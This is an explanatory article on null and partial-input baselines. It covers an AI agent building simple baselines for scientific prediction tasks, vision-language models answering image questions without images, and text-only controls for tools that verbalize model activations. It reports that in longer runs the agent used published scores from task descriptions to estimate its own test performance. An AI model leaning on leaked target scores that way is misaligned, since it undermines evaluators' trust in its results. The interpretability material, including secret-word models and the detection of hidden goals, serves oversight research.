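Each script had 30 minutes and four processors, without the graphics processor that researchers normally use to train large neural networks. The agent had no internet access and no pretrained weights, which are the learned values of an already trained network. Ellington and colleagues excluded these weights because public data used to train them might have included the test cases. Several of the published methods depend on pretrained weights. NucleicBERT, for example, is a language model pretrained on RNA sequences.

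### Simple baseline strength

Ellington and colleagues report the results as "simple baseline strength", a score normalised so that the trivial predictor gets 0 and the published method gets 1.

In one task, a model must pick out mutations that change how active a gene is. The metric, AUROC, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen mutation with an effect above one without, so a trivial predictor scores 0.50. The published method scored 0.80. A simple model that scored 0.78 would have a strength of

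(0.78 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.28 / 0.30 ≈ 93%

The agent did much worse than this on the actual task. Its median strength was below 50%, which means a score below 0.65.

The trivial predictor is needed because raw scores from different tasks are hard to compare. One paper's method predicted how chemicals change gene expression, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the measurements, but a trivial predictor already reached 0.86. Another paper's method predicted how charge carriers behave in perovskites, a class of materials used in solar cells. It explained 96% of the variation, while a trivial predictor explained none.

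A strong simple baseline is harder to beat than the trivial predictor, because a new design has to extract more information from the inputs than standard tools can.

### Results

The researchers took the median strength of the successful attempts at each task. Across the 36 tasks, the median of these figures was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. The mean is lower because the agent did badly on a few tasks, with a strength below 50% on six of them:

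- the effects of mutations on gene activity
- the energies of molecules sticking to a catalyst
- the energies of the molecule DHA
- the energies of molecules in different shapes
- the binding of DNA strands to each other
- the location of proteins within the cell

In all six, the agent received raw sequences, atomic coordinates or text strings describing structures, and had to work out useful features itself. But the agent also started from raw sequences when it predicted how RNA folds, and it matched or nearly matched NucleicBERT's score, so raw inputs alone do not explain the low scores.

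In 23 of the 180 attempts, the script crashed and produced no predictions, nearly always because of an ordinary programming bug. The medians exclude these attempts. Counting each as zero lowers the mean strength to 79.6%, but the median stays at 95.5%. All six of the weakest tasks had at least one crash, and the results for two of them are each based on only two successful attempts.

A high strength is more informative than a low one. If the comparison is sound, a high strength proves that a simple model can reach the score, because the agent built one. A low strength shows only that the agent did not find such a model in one run. A better programmer or a second try might have found one, so the six weak tasks are not good evidence that deep learning was necessary.

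### More time and less information

Ellington and colleagues ran two further experiments on nine tasks, four of them from the main set. In the first, they gave the agent more computing time. The mean strength was 88% whether the script had 30 minutes or 150. It rose to 90% when the agent's own accuracy estimates were used to choose which of five attempts to submit, to 92% with ten rounds of revision, and to 96% with five hours of revision. With so few tasks, none of these gains is statistically significant. The comparison is also flawed because in the longer runs the agent could usually read the published method's score in the task description, which the researchers had edited for the 30-minute attempts. In two of the five-hour runs, the agent used published scores to estimate how its own model would do on the test.

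In the second experiment, the researchers withheld information about the study:

| What the agent received | Median strength |
|---|---|
| Full paper, all training data | 88% |
| Abstract, all training data | 83% |
| No paper text, all training data | 82% |
| Abstract, half of the training data | 80% |
| Abstract, a tenth of the training data | 62% |
| Abstract and test inputs, no training data | 17% |
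| Abstract only | 0% |
| Names of the data columns and the metric only | 0% |

Only the last three rows differ significantly from the first. The agent evidently got most of its accuracy by fitting models to the data and gained little from reading the paper.

But the task description could matter a lot. On the finger-force task, the agent's strength was 101% in the main study but 15% in this experiment, where it had the full paper but not the description. The description included an instruction to fit a separate model for each subject and each direction of movement. So the person who prepares a task can supply part of the expertise that makes the baseline strong.

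### In what sense the models were simple

The agent's prompt called for "a reasonable baseline model", which did not have to be simple. Of the 157 scripts that produced scores, 85 used gradient-boosted trees. This method adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the result can be too complicated for a person to follow. PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, appeared in 47 scripts. Neither kind of model is as simple as the additive rule for pairs of genes.

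The simple models needed only half an hour on ordinary processors, with standard software and no pretraining. But the agent used a good deal of knowledge to build them. Some scripts used RDKit, a chemistry library that can turn a molecule's structure into numerical features. A standard model can do well with well-chosen features because much of the difficult work is done before training starts.

The meaning of a tie therefore depends on what the agent built. If boosted trees matched the published network, a neural network was not needed for that score. If the agent trained a small neural network, the tie shows only that the paper's particular design, pretraining or extra computing power was not needed. What the simple model lacked varied between tasks and could vary between attempts, so drawing a conclusion about any one of the 12 papers would require checking the scripts for that task.

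### How fair the comparison was

The task descriptions included the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks, and the agent read the description in every attempt. Seeing the score probably did little to inflate the main results. The score contains no information about the answers to individual test cases, and the agent had only one run, so it could not keep adjusting its model until it reached the target. An audit of the scripts found none that used the published score.

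Claude Opus 5 might also have seen the papers or their data during its training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, and 20 of the 36 papers are dated June 2026 or later, but preprints and datasets often appear before the journal article. The experiment with withheld data is stronger evidence against memorisation. When the agent had the abstract and the real test inputs but no training data, its median strength was 17%, and it should have done much better if it had memorised the answers. It may still have remembered which methods work well on such data.

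Chance is a bigger problem for the count of 12 ties and wins. Each task used a single fold (one division of the data into training and test cases). For 13 tasks, the original researchers had used several folds but published a single number, sometimes an average, so the agent's result on one fold is compared with a figure for all of them. An unusually easy or hard fold matters most when the published method is only slightly better than the trivial predictor. On the solubility task, the trivial predictor's error was 1.10 and the published method's was 0.95, so a change of just 0.03 in the simple model's error would change its strength by about 20 percentage points. Repeated attempts on the same fold also varied, typically over a range of 10 points. A strength of 98% is therefore hard to distinguish from one of 102%, and the count might well be different with other folds.

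Ellington and colleagues also took the published scores from the papers instead of rerunning the models. This favours the published methods in one respect, because their developers could spend as much time and computing power as they liked. For one task, the published score is the best of 488 versions of the model. But the simple models may have had an advantage on other tasks, where code or data had changed since publication. The researchers had to reconstruct those tasks, and the new versions could be easier than the originals. They also dropped one of the original ten tasks from the experiment on computing time, because the number of times a row appeared in the test file revealed that row's answer. Running each published model on the same files as the simple model would remove most of this uncertainty, since any change in difficulty would then affect both.

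### What the last 5% can contain

A strength of 95% sounds like a near tie, but it measures how far the simple model has come from the trivial predictor. It does not directly show how close the model is to the published method. When the metric is an error, the two are related by

simple error / published error = 1 + (1 − strength) × (trivial error / published error − 1)

If the trivial predictor is only slightly worse than the published method, the missing 5% is negligible. If it is many times worse, 5% of the gap can be larger than the published method's whole error. The table applies the formula to three of the tasks, assuming a strength of exactly 95%:

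| Task | Trivial error | Published error | Error at 95% strength | Ratio to published error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility of organic molecules | 1.102 | 0.950 | 0.958 | 1.01 |
| Electron energy levels in molecules | 0.432 | 0.053 | 0.072 | 1.36 |
| Energies of carbon chains | 11.206 | 0.254 | 0.802 | 3.16 |

A chemist would hardly notice the difference for solubility, but for carbon chains the simple model's error would be more than three times the published model's. A chemist who needed an error below 0.5 could use the published model but not the simple one, even though the simple model's strength is 95%.

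The percentage also depends on the choice of trivial predictor. In the earlier example, the simple model scored 0.78, the published method 0.80 and the trivial predictor 0.50, which gave the simple model a strength of 93%. If the researchers had instead used a fixed rule that scored 0.70 as the trivial predictor, the strength would have been 80%.

An average can also hide important gains. The deep models of gene perturbation had their clearest advantage on a minority of hard cases, and a published method in this study could likewise gain its last 5% on the cases scientists care about most. Ellington and colleagues accept that equal steps in strength may not be equally useful, and that a tie in accuracy doesn't measure other contributions, such as scientific insight. To judge whether a new method is worth the extra resources, a reader needs the raw scores and the accuracy the application requires.

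## Questions answered with part of the input missing

The simple models in the previous section received the same data as the published methods but processed it more simply. A partial-input baseline receives only part of the input, so if it does well, that part contains enough clues to reach that score. In 2018 such baselines exposed flaws in popular datasets of sentences. In 2026 researchers applied them to AI models that answer questions about images, and the models kept much of their accuracy without the images.

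### Judging two sentences from one

In natural language inference, a model compares a hypothesis with a premise, so the task should require both sentences. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) checked ten datasets by training a standard neural network on the hypotheses alone. On six of them, the network beat the majority-class guess, which always gives the most common label. On SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs, it was right 69.0% of the time, against 34.3% for the majority guess. On SPR, it reached 86.6%, while the best published model that used both sentences reached 80.6%. On the other four datasets, it scored exactly the same as the majority guess.

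The clues in SNLI came from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. Paid online workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that the workers probably picked up some of these habits from the example in their instructions. Its premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", and its hypotheses were that there are animals outdoors (true), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (possible) and that the pets are sitting on a couch (false). Workers likewise made true hypotheses by choosing a more general word, such as "animal" or "instrument", and possible ones by adding a purpose or a detail. For false ones, they often negated something or described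 a person asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" was also a clue that a hypothesis was false, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

Poliak and colleagues measured how much a single word gives away:

p(label | word) = count(word with label) / count(word)

The three labels are about equally common in SNLI, so an uninformative word would score about 0.33 for each. "Sleeping" scored 0.88 for contradiction, and "Nobody" scored 1.00.

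Some of the clues are less of a flaw than others. Many SPR hypotheses state that something was sentient, and a model can tell without the premise, from knowledge about the world, that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. In another dataset, FN+, an automatic procedure had swapped words for supposed paraphrases, and the bad swaps produced false hypotheses such as "That is the way the system creations". A model could do well there by spotting bad grammar. The hypothesis-only score does not show which kind of clue a model used, so someone has to look at the examples to find out.

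Gururangan and colleagues also asked how much these clues had helped the leading models of the time. They called a test example easy if a hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it did not. Three leading models scored 92–93% on SNLI's easy examples and 69–73% on the hard ones, and they concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. But the hard examples are by definition those the classifier got wrong from the hypothesis alone, so a model that gives any weight to the hypothesis's wording will do worse on them. Scores of about 70% on these examples also suggest that the models were using the premise.

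Hypotheses written by language models were easier to classify without the premise than those written by the SNLI workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three language models the workers' instructions. Hypothesis-only classifiers were right 86% to 96% of the time on the resulting data, compared with 72% on the human-written sentences. More than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 45,000 contradictions contained the phrase "swimming in a pool".

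### Questions about images with no image attached

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent such models questions about images without attaching any. They call an answer a mirage if it describes the absent image with no sign of doubt. On 200 questions in 20 categories, all the leading models they tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, gave a Texas licence plate number. When the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

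Many of the answers given without images were also correct. Asadi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5-Pro and Gemini 3-Pro on three medical benchmarks (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three general ones (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). They ran each model on every benchmark twice, once normally and once with the images or video frames removed. They did not tell the models that anything was missing, and the prompt usually still included an instruction to answer from the image. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

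Asadi and colleagues then built a partial-input baseline of the older kind by training a model without the images. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. On held-out test questions, it outscored all the frontier models and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The language model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so the questions were probably not in its original training data.

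The small model had an advantage over the radiologists, and possibly over the general-purpose models, because it was trained on questions written in the same way as the test. Its win shows that the text of ReXVQA contains enough clues for a top score, but not that the other models relied on them. To measure what the X-rays add, one could train a vision-language model on the same 100,000 questions with their X-rays and compare its score with the small model's.

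### Subtracting chance

Asadi and colleagues summarise their results with a "mirage score":

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Random guessing contributes to both accuracies, and the formula does not subtract it. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right with images and 56% without. Its mirage score is 56/80, or 70%. But a model that knew nothing would get 25%, so the fairer comparison is

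(accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance) = (56 − 25) / (80 − 25) ≈ 56%

This is a normalised score with chance as the null and the model's own full-input accuracy as the reference. Correcting for chance matters most for yes/no questions, where chance is 50%. A model that gets 70% right with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 71% (50/70), although it has extracted nothing from the text. All 430 VQA-RAD questions in this study are yes/no.

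Asadi and colleagues report how many questions each of three models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks, so the models' scores can be corrected. The table sets chance at 20% for the two medical benchmarks, which have up to five options per question, and 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
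|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
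| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The average falls from 63% to 47%. That is still high for models that saw no images, so the main finding holds in a weaker form. Asadi and colleagues also make the headline claim that, for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy gained by adding them. That claim does not fully hold in these counts, though they may come from a separate run. Gemini-3-Pro had 32.1% accuracy without images on MicroVQA and gained 36.7 points with them, and on MedXpertQA-MM it had 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. On yes/no questions the claim would mean little anyway, because a coin flip gets 50% and the images can add at most another 50 points.

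On all three benchmarks, Gemini-3-Pro was the most accurate of the three models when given images and the least accurate without them. A single average for "frontier models" doesn't show this.

### How the prompt changes the null

Researchers had tested benchmarks without images before, but they usually told the model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare this approach with giving no warning. They warned the model by adding two sentences to the prompt, saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower with the warning on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better without the warning in 23, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

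This seems odd, because the warning is true and takes no information away. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question's text when it knows the image is missing, but makes up a plausible image when it assumes one is there. On their account, the made-up image leads it to use associations between questions, images and answers that it would not use when openly guessing. They also found that Gemini-3-Pro became more accurate on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to those datasets, or some of the questions themselves.

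Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) offer a similar account in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. Training examples almost always come with the right image, so nothing in training determines what a model does without one. If the model fills in the most likely image for the question, it will answer as if it had seen that image. People tend to collect images that show something noteworthy. This would explain why, when Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose non-existent scans and skin photos, it reported disease far more often than a normal result.

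These explanations are untested, and the guessing prompt differed in more than one way, since it also asked for a reason. Whatever the explanation, the same model with the same missing input is a stronger or weaker null depending on a sentence or two in the prompt. The MicroVQA team had used guessing to find and remove questions with language shortcuts, and a weak null would have missed some of those questions.

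A null can also score badly because the model does not answer. Ahmed and colleagues gave five models 4,751 questions with the images removed. GPT-5.5 returned an empty response 79% of the time, and others often replied that they needed the image. Such replies are sensible in a product, but they give no information about the clues in the text. A null that scores below chance is usually a sign that something is wrong with the test. On MMMU-Pro, the five models averaged 6% without images and 10% with them, far below the 25% expected from guessing. This is most likely because Ahmed and colleagues had capped the length of responses, which cut off long answers.

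### Removing the compromised questions

As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean. It has three main steps:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Run all the models on the remaining questions, with images.

They applied it to the three models and three benchmarks in the table above. It removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro. On the remaining questions, accuracy with images fell to 15–23% on MicroVQA and 39–52% on MedXpertQA-MM, but only to 67–73% on MMMU-Pro.

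Much of this removal could be due to luck. If three models guess at random, at least one will be right on 49% of questions with five options (1 − 0.8³) and 58% of questions with four. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their five models, and it flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would have flagged 70%. The 17.5% it flagged among open-ended questions is more meaningful, because those are hard to get right by luck.

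The counts for MicroVQA support the same conclusion. If the three models' correct answers had been independent of one another, together they would have covered 79% of the benchmark. They covered 77%. So there was hardly any common set of questions that text alone could answer, and a second run might well remove a different set. The text of MicroVQA seems to improve the odds a little on many questions, and deleting questions cannot fix that. On the other two benchmarks, the models' correct answers overlapped more.

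The cleaned scores are also hard to interpret. All three models got every remaining question wrong without the image, so a model that ignored images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. The 15–23% on MicroVQA therefore should not be compared with chance, although it is close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute and recommend them only for ranking the models used in the cleaning. Two of the three rankings changed, but by small margins. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by about 5 questions out of 428, and on MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini-2.5-Pro by about 10 out of 514.

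Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 that filtering can bring clues back. If one removes every contradiction that contains the word "no", the remaining sentences with "no" mostly have the other two labels, so the word becomes a clue again. They thought balancing such clues across the labels was better than deleting the examples.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) give another reason why cleaning the text may not be enough. They hypothesise that mirages have two causes. In some cases the model answers from the wording alone, and in others it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. Only the first depends on clues in the text. As evidence, they trained small classifiers to recognise mirage-like answers from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The classifiers worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short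 questions contain few clues to the answer. In one of the two models studied, reading the question made the correct answer less probable on average on VQA-RAD, but more probable on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues could not observe directly whether a model had used the image, so they labelled an answer mirage-like if it closely resembled the model's answer without the image. However, the two answers can also agree because the image confirmed what the text suggested.

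### How much the images add

Ahmed and colleagues show why training might leave a model free to ignore images. Models learn by lowering a loss, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. The best model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best model overall, and the difference is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

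H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, given the variables after the bar. The difference, I, is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the question nearly settles the answer, the difference is close to zero, and training hardly rewards the model for using the image.

The accuracy gained from images is a rough practical counterpart of this quantity, and it varies enormously. These are averages over the five models, mostly excluding GPT-5.5 because of its empty responses:

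| Benchmark | Subject | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 12% | 89% |
| TextVQA | Writing in photos | 9% | 84% |
| ReXVQA | Chest X-rays | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA | Microscopy | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Expert medicine | 41% | 43% |

A long description of a patient may suggest the diagnosis without the scan, but nobody can guess the total on an invoice they haven't seen. A mirage score averaged over benchmarks therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks the researchers chose. The gain from seeing the images also depends on the model. On MedXpertQA-MM, these five models gained about 1 point from the images, while the three in Asadi and colleagues' counts gained between 17 and 40 points.

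### Missing, blank and wrong images

Researchers can remove an image from a question by leaving it out, replacing it with a blank one or swapping in the image from another question. Swapping, which is a shuffled-input null, can give very different results from using a blank image. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (October 2026) tested AI models that judge material containing images. Four proprietary judges changed their verdicts 77% of the time when the image was blank, but only 57% of the time when it was the wrong image. Four open-weight judges, whose learned values are public, showed the opposite pattern, with 24% for blank images and 41% for wrong ones. A changed verdict on a blank image shows that the model detects the lack of content, but testing whether it uses what an image shows requires changing what the image shows.

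Even then, a model may fail to react because it cannot make out the relevant detail, rather than because it ignores the image. The same paper recommends first checking whether the judge can detect the detail in the original image. In the paper's control, re-encoding the image without altering its meaning changed 3.8% of verdicts on average, so the judges were not simply unstable.

Two other follow-ups tried to stop models from answering when the image is unsuitable. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) built a filter that compares the question with each region of the image and blocks the answer if they don't match. They tested it by pairing each question with four images: the right one, a wrong one of the same kind, a wrong one of a different kind and a blank. Their mirage rate is the share of all cases in which a model answers although the image is wrong or blank.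 Three quarters of the cases have a wrong or blank image, so the rate can't exceed 75%. Without the filter, the 14 models had rates of 57% to 75%, so the worst ones answered practically every time. The filter lowered the rate to 7.5%.

A trivial filter that blocks every answer does even better on this metric, with a mirage rate of zero. Miah and colleagues therefore also report how often the filter correctly classifies an image as related, unrelated or blank. It was right 83.5% of the time, whereas calling every image unrelated would be right 50% of the time.

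Ahmed and colleagues trained the models themselves to decline, using the same four versions of each question. Across 15 training runs on 10 models, the share of wrong or blank images that led to a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. However, the models also declined some questions with the right image. These refusals rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Wrong images of the same kind remained the hardest, and this model still produced mirages on 24% of them.

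In one of their control experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained only on right and blank images. It learned to decline every blank image but still answered normally on 92% of the wrong ones, a failure that a test using only blank images would have missed.

### When the baseline fails

A dataset can still contain a clue to the answer when a partial-input baseline scores low, because the clue may lie in the combination of the parts. In the example from Feng and colleagues in the first section, a model needed only the word "camera" from the premise to label a hypothesis about a crying boy correctly. The most similar training examples had premises about children smiling at the camera and hypotheses about children crying, so "camera" paired with "crying" had become a sign of contradiction.

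They also constructed a dataset with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that the two words together determined the label. For example, when the premise contained A, the label was entailment if the hypothesis contained B, neutral if it contained D and contradiction if it contained F. Each code word appeared equally often with all three labels, so a model given only one sentence could learn nothing from its code word. Given both, it could get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

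For the same reason, filtering a dataset with partial-input baselines gives limited protection. SWAG, a test in which a model chooses the best continuation of a text, uses wrong answers selected to fool such baselines and other simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger language model, later solved the test easily with the full input. Feng and colleagues take this as a warning that a dataset may be just difficult enough to fool the baselines used to build it. More recently, MMMU-Pro was filtered to remove questions that text-only models could solve, yet the three models in the first table still got 45% to 50% right without images.

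How researchers withhold the input also matters. Feng and colleagues describe a partial-input baseline as a new model trained from scratch on the reduced input, so it learns to exploit whatever clues are left. Asadi and colleagues mostly took finished models and left out the images only at test time. Such a model has not been trained to make the most of the text, so if it fails, that is weaker evidence that the text is free of clues. The small model trained on ReXVQA questions is the more demanding test. Researchers face the same choice when they withhold a model's activations from tools that interpret them.

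### When the baseline succeeds

A high score on partial input shows that a model could do without the missing part, but a model given the full input may still use that part. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this with a person who learns a task from examples that happen to contain giveaways. The person has to rely on the giveaways when half of each question is hidden, but may well do the task properly when shown the whole question.

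Their test with rewritten examples, described in the first section, included its own null, a model that sees both sentences but only counts words and short phrases. It got 16% of the edited standard examples right and 24% of those from the related task. The edits had therefore not introduced a new giveaway that word counts could pick up, and the full model's much higher accuracy is good evidence that it used the premise. They also found that the full model was generally more confident of the correct answer than the hypothesis-only model, even on examples that both got right.

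Asadi and colleagues' data, though collected for another purpose, contain similar evidence that models used the images, at least on MMMU-Pro. After cleaning, MMMU-Pro consisted of 428 questions that all three models had got wrong without images. With the images, the models answered 67% to 73% of them correctly. Random variation between runs would make some of these answers correct, but guessing afresh among four options would give only about 25%.

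## Tools that describe a model's internal states in words

A verbalizer is a tool that describes a language model's internal states in plain English. Its developers hope to learn things that are not apparent from the model's text, such as a hidden goal. The natural null withholds the model's activations, much as partial-input baselines for questions about images withhold the picture. In 2026, such a null matched a trained verbalizer on a standard test. Developers have also been designing tests that nobody could pass just by reading the text.

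### How a verbalizer works

The method needs two language models, the target model under study and a verbalizer, which is often a copy of the target. When the target processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers copy activations from one layer and insert them into the verbalizer's computation while it processes a question. The verbalizer then generates an answer without receiving the text.

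*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines two designs. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into the verbalizer, and needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the model being studied. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of every token into a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations.

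Both designs are supposed to provide privileged information, which is information that researchers can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Suppose the target model reads a text that mentions Alice, and a researcher asks the verbalizer which country Alice comes from. The verbalizer might report a country encoded in the target's activations. But it might recover only the name "Alice" and supply the country from its own training, in which case the researcher could have asked the verbalizer directly, without the target.

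### The same model with only the text

For the null baseline in their first experiment, Li and colleagues gave the same language model the text and the question but no activations. As with the verbalizer, the user enters a text and a question and gets an answer.

The test came from earlier papers on verbalizers. It covers six categories of fact: countries' currencies, the countries that foods come from, athletes' positions, athletes' sports, the companies behind products and the constellations of stars. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. Li and colleagues used small versions of two models, Llama 3 and Ministral, each as both target and verbalizer. These are the average accuracies:

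| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The scoring favoured the verbalizers. Patchscopes produced one answer for each layer of the verbalizer and got credit if any was right, while the text-only model sometimes used up its 20 tokens before reaching the answer. The token limit may be why LIT, which learns to give short answers in training, did significantly better than the text-only model on athletes' sports and positions with Llama 3. It did significantly worse on foods.

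Even a clear win over this null would have been hard to interpret. The answer key contains facts about the world, so a verbalizer would be marked wrong for accurately reporting a mistaken belief of the target, and marked right for answering correctly from its own knowledge without using the target at all.

### Recovering the text from the activations

Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations contain enough of the text to explain LIT's score. They trained a separate model, an inverter, on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They applied it to the activations from the fact test and had an ordinary Llama 3 answer the questions from the reconstructed text. Llama 3's accuracy, averaged over the six categories, was again 0.64.

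The inverter did worse when given only one token's activation. Its accuracy averaged about 0.25 or 0.30, depending on the type of inverter, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But much of Patchscopes' score came from its many attempts. With only one source layer and one insertion layer, it averaged about 0.10.

The experiment shows that a verbalizer could reach LIT's score by implicitly rebuilding the text, which researchers call text inversion. However, LIT may work differently.

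### When the two models know different facts

To separate what the target had learned from what the verbalizer had learned, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They trained the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them. The verbalizer was not trained on this material, so it would need the target's activations to answer questions about these people reliably.

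There were three versions of the data. In the first, the attributes fitted the social associations of each person's name. In the second, the team shuffled the attributes between people, and in the third, both the names and the attributes were made up. The table gives average accuracies over the six attributes, with Llama 3:

| Invented people | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
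| Attributes shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT beats the null in the first row, by the widest margin on countries (72% against 36%). Li and colleagues attribute its strong results to its short answers, so a fairer null would be a text-only model also trained to answer briefly. The second row suggests that LIT had been guessing from the names. When the target had been trained on shuffled facts, the verbalizers' answers also matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones it had learned. The 12% for Patchscopes probably reflects lucky guesses, since there are few common sports and board games.

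Next, the team taught a verbalizer the made-up facts. LIT averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35% when the target model had also learned the facts, and 27% and 37% when the target had never encountered them. Li and colleagues conclude that verbalizers' outputs tend to reflect the verbalizers' own knowledge.

The evidence is weaker that the verbalizers missed information present in the activations. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the target's activations, averaged only 25% on the made-up facts, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The target could give the facts when prompted, but it may retrieve someone's favourite drink only when a question requires it. If so, even a perfect verbalizer would have found little about these facts in the activations. The experiment needed a positive control that could reliably read the attributes from the activations.

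### Questions designed to resist text inversion

A team led by Adam Karvonen introduced a more general verbalizer, the activation oracle, in 2025. It is a language model trained on about a million examples to answer questions about another model's activations. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, give the formula for inserting an activation:

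new state = r + s‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

Here r is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder token, h is the target's activation, and s is a strength setting, normally 1. The method uses only the direction of h and rescales it to the length of r, so that the oracle receives numbers of a typical size.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) accept that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate. They think LatentQA, the question set used to train LIT and the first oracles, mostly encourages text inversion because it asks about details of the prompt. For their own training set, they had a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from that part's activations.

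They also released AObench, a set of tests designed with the same confound in mind. With the new questions and three other changes to training, the oracle's score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. But beating chance is easier than beating a model that reads the text. Each question should also be checked with a text-only null, because the language model that wrote it may have misjudged whether it resists inversion.

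In one such comparison, Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last token's activation, and 2.10 when it received the last 50 tokens' activations. With 50 tokens, it scored higher than the target model did when answering the same question from the full text. The comparison can therefore be unfair to the verbalizer if it gets a single activation while the null gets a whole page of text. Bauer and colleagues also acknowledge that in many settings, reading the model's reasoning can provide the same insight as the oracle.

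### Secret words

A cleaner solution is to give the target a secret that never appears in its text. In the task Torrielli and colleagues used, researchers train 20 copies of a model, each to hint at one secret word without naming it. They send each copy a message such as "Hint me", record its activations as it processes the message, and ask the oracle for the secret word.

The message is the same for all 20 copies, so without the activations the oracle's input would be identical too. It could then be right at most one time in 20. This null follows from the design, so it doesn't need to be run. Across 6,000 samples per oracle, four oracles named the word 22% to 43% of the time in free text. When they had to choose from a list of the 20 words, they were right 53% to 65% of the time. The activations therefore supplied information that wasn't in the message.

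The result depends on where researchers record the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) recorded them while the target wrote its reply. When the reply was a clue to a word, an oracle named the word 93% of the time, but a person reading the clue might have guessed it too. Recovery remained strong when targets trained to give hints wrote controlled or uninformative text, but it was harder for targets trained to refuse.

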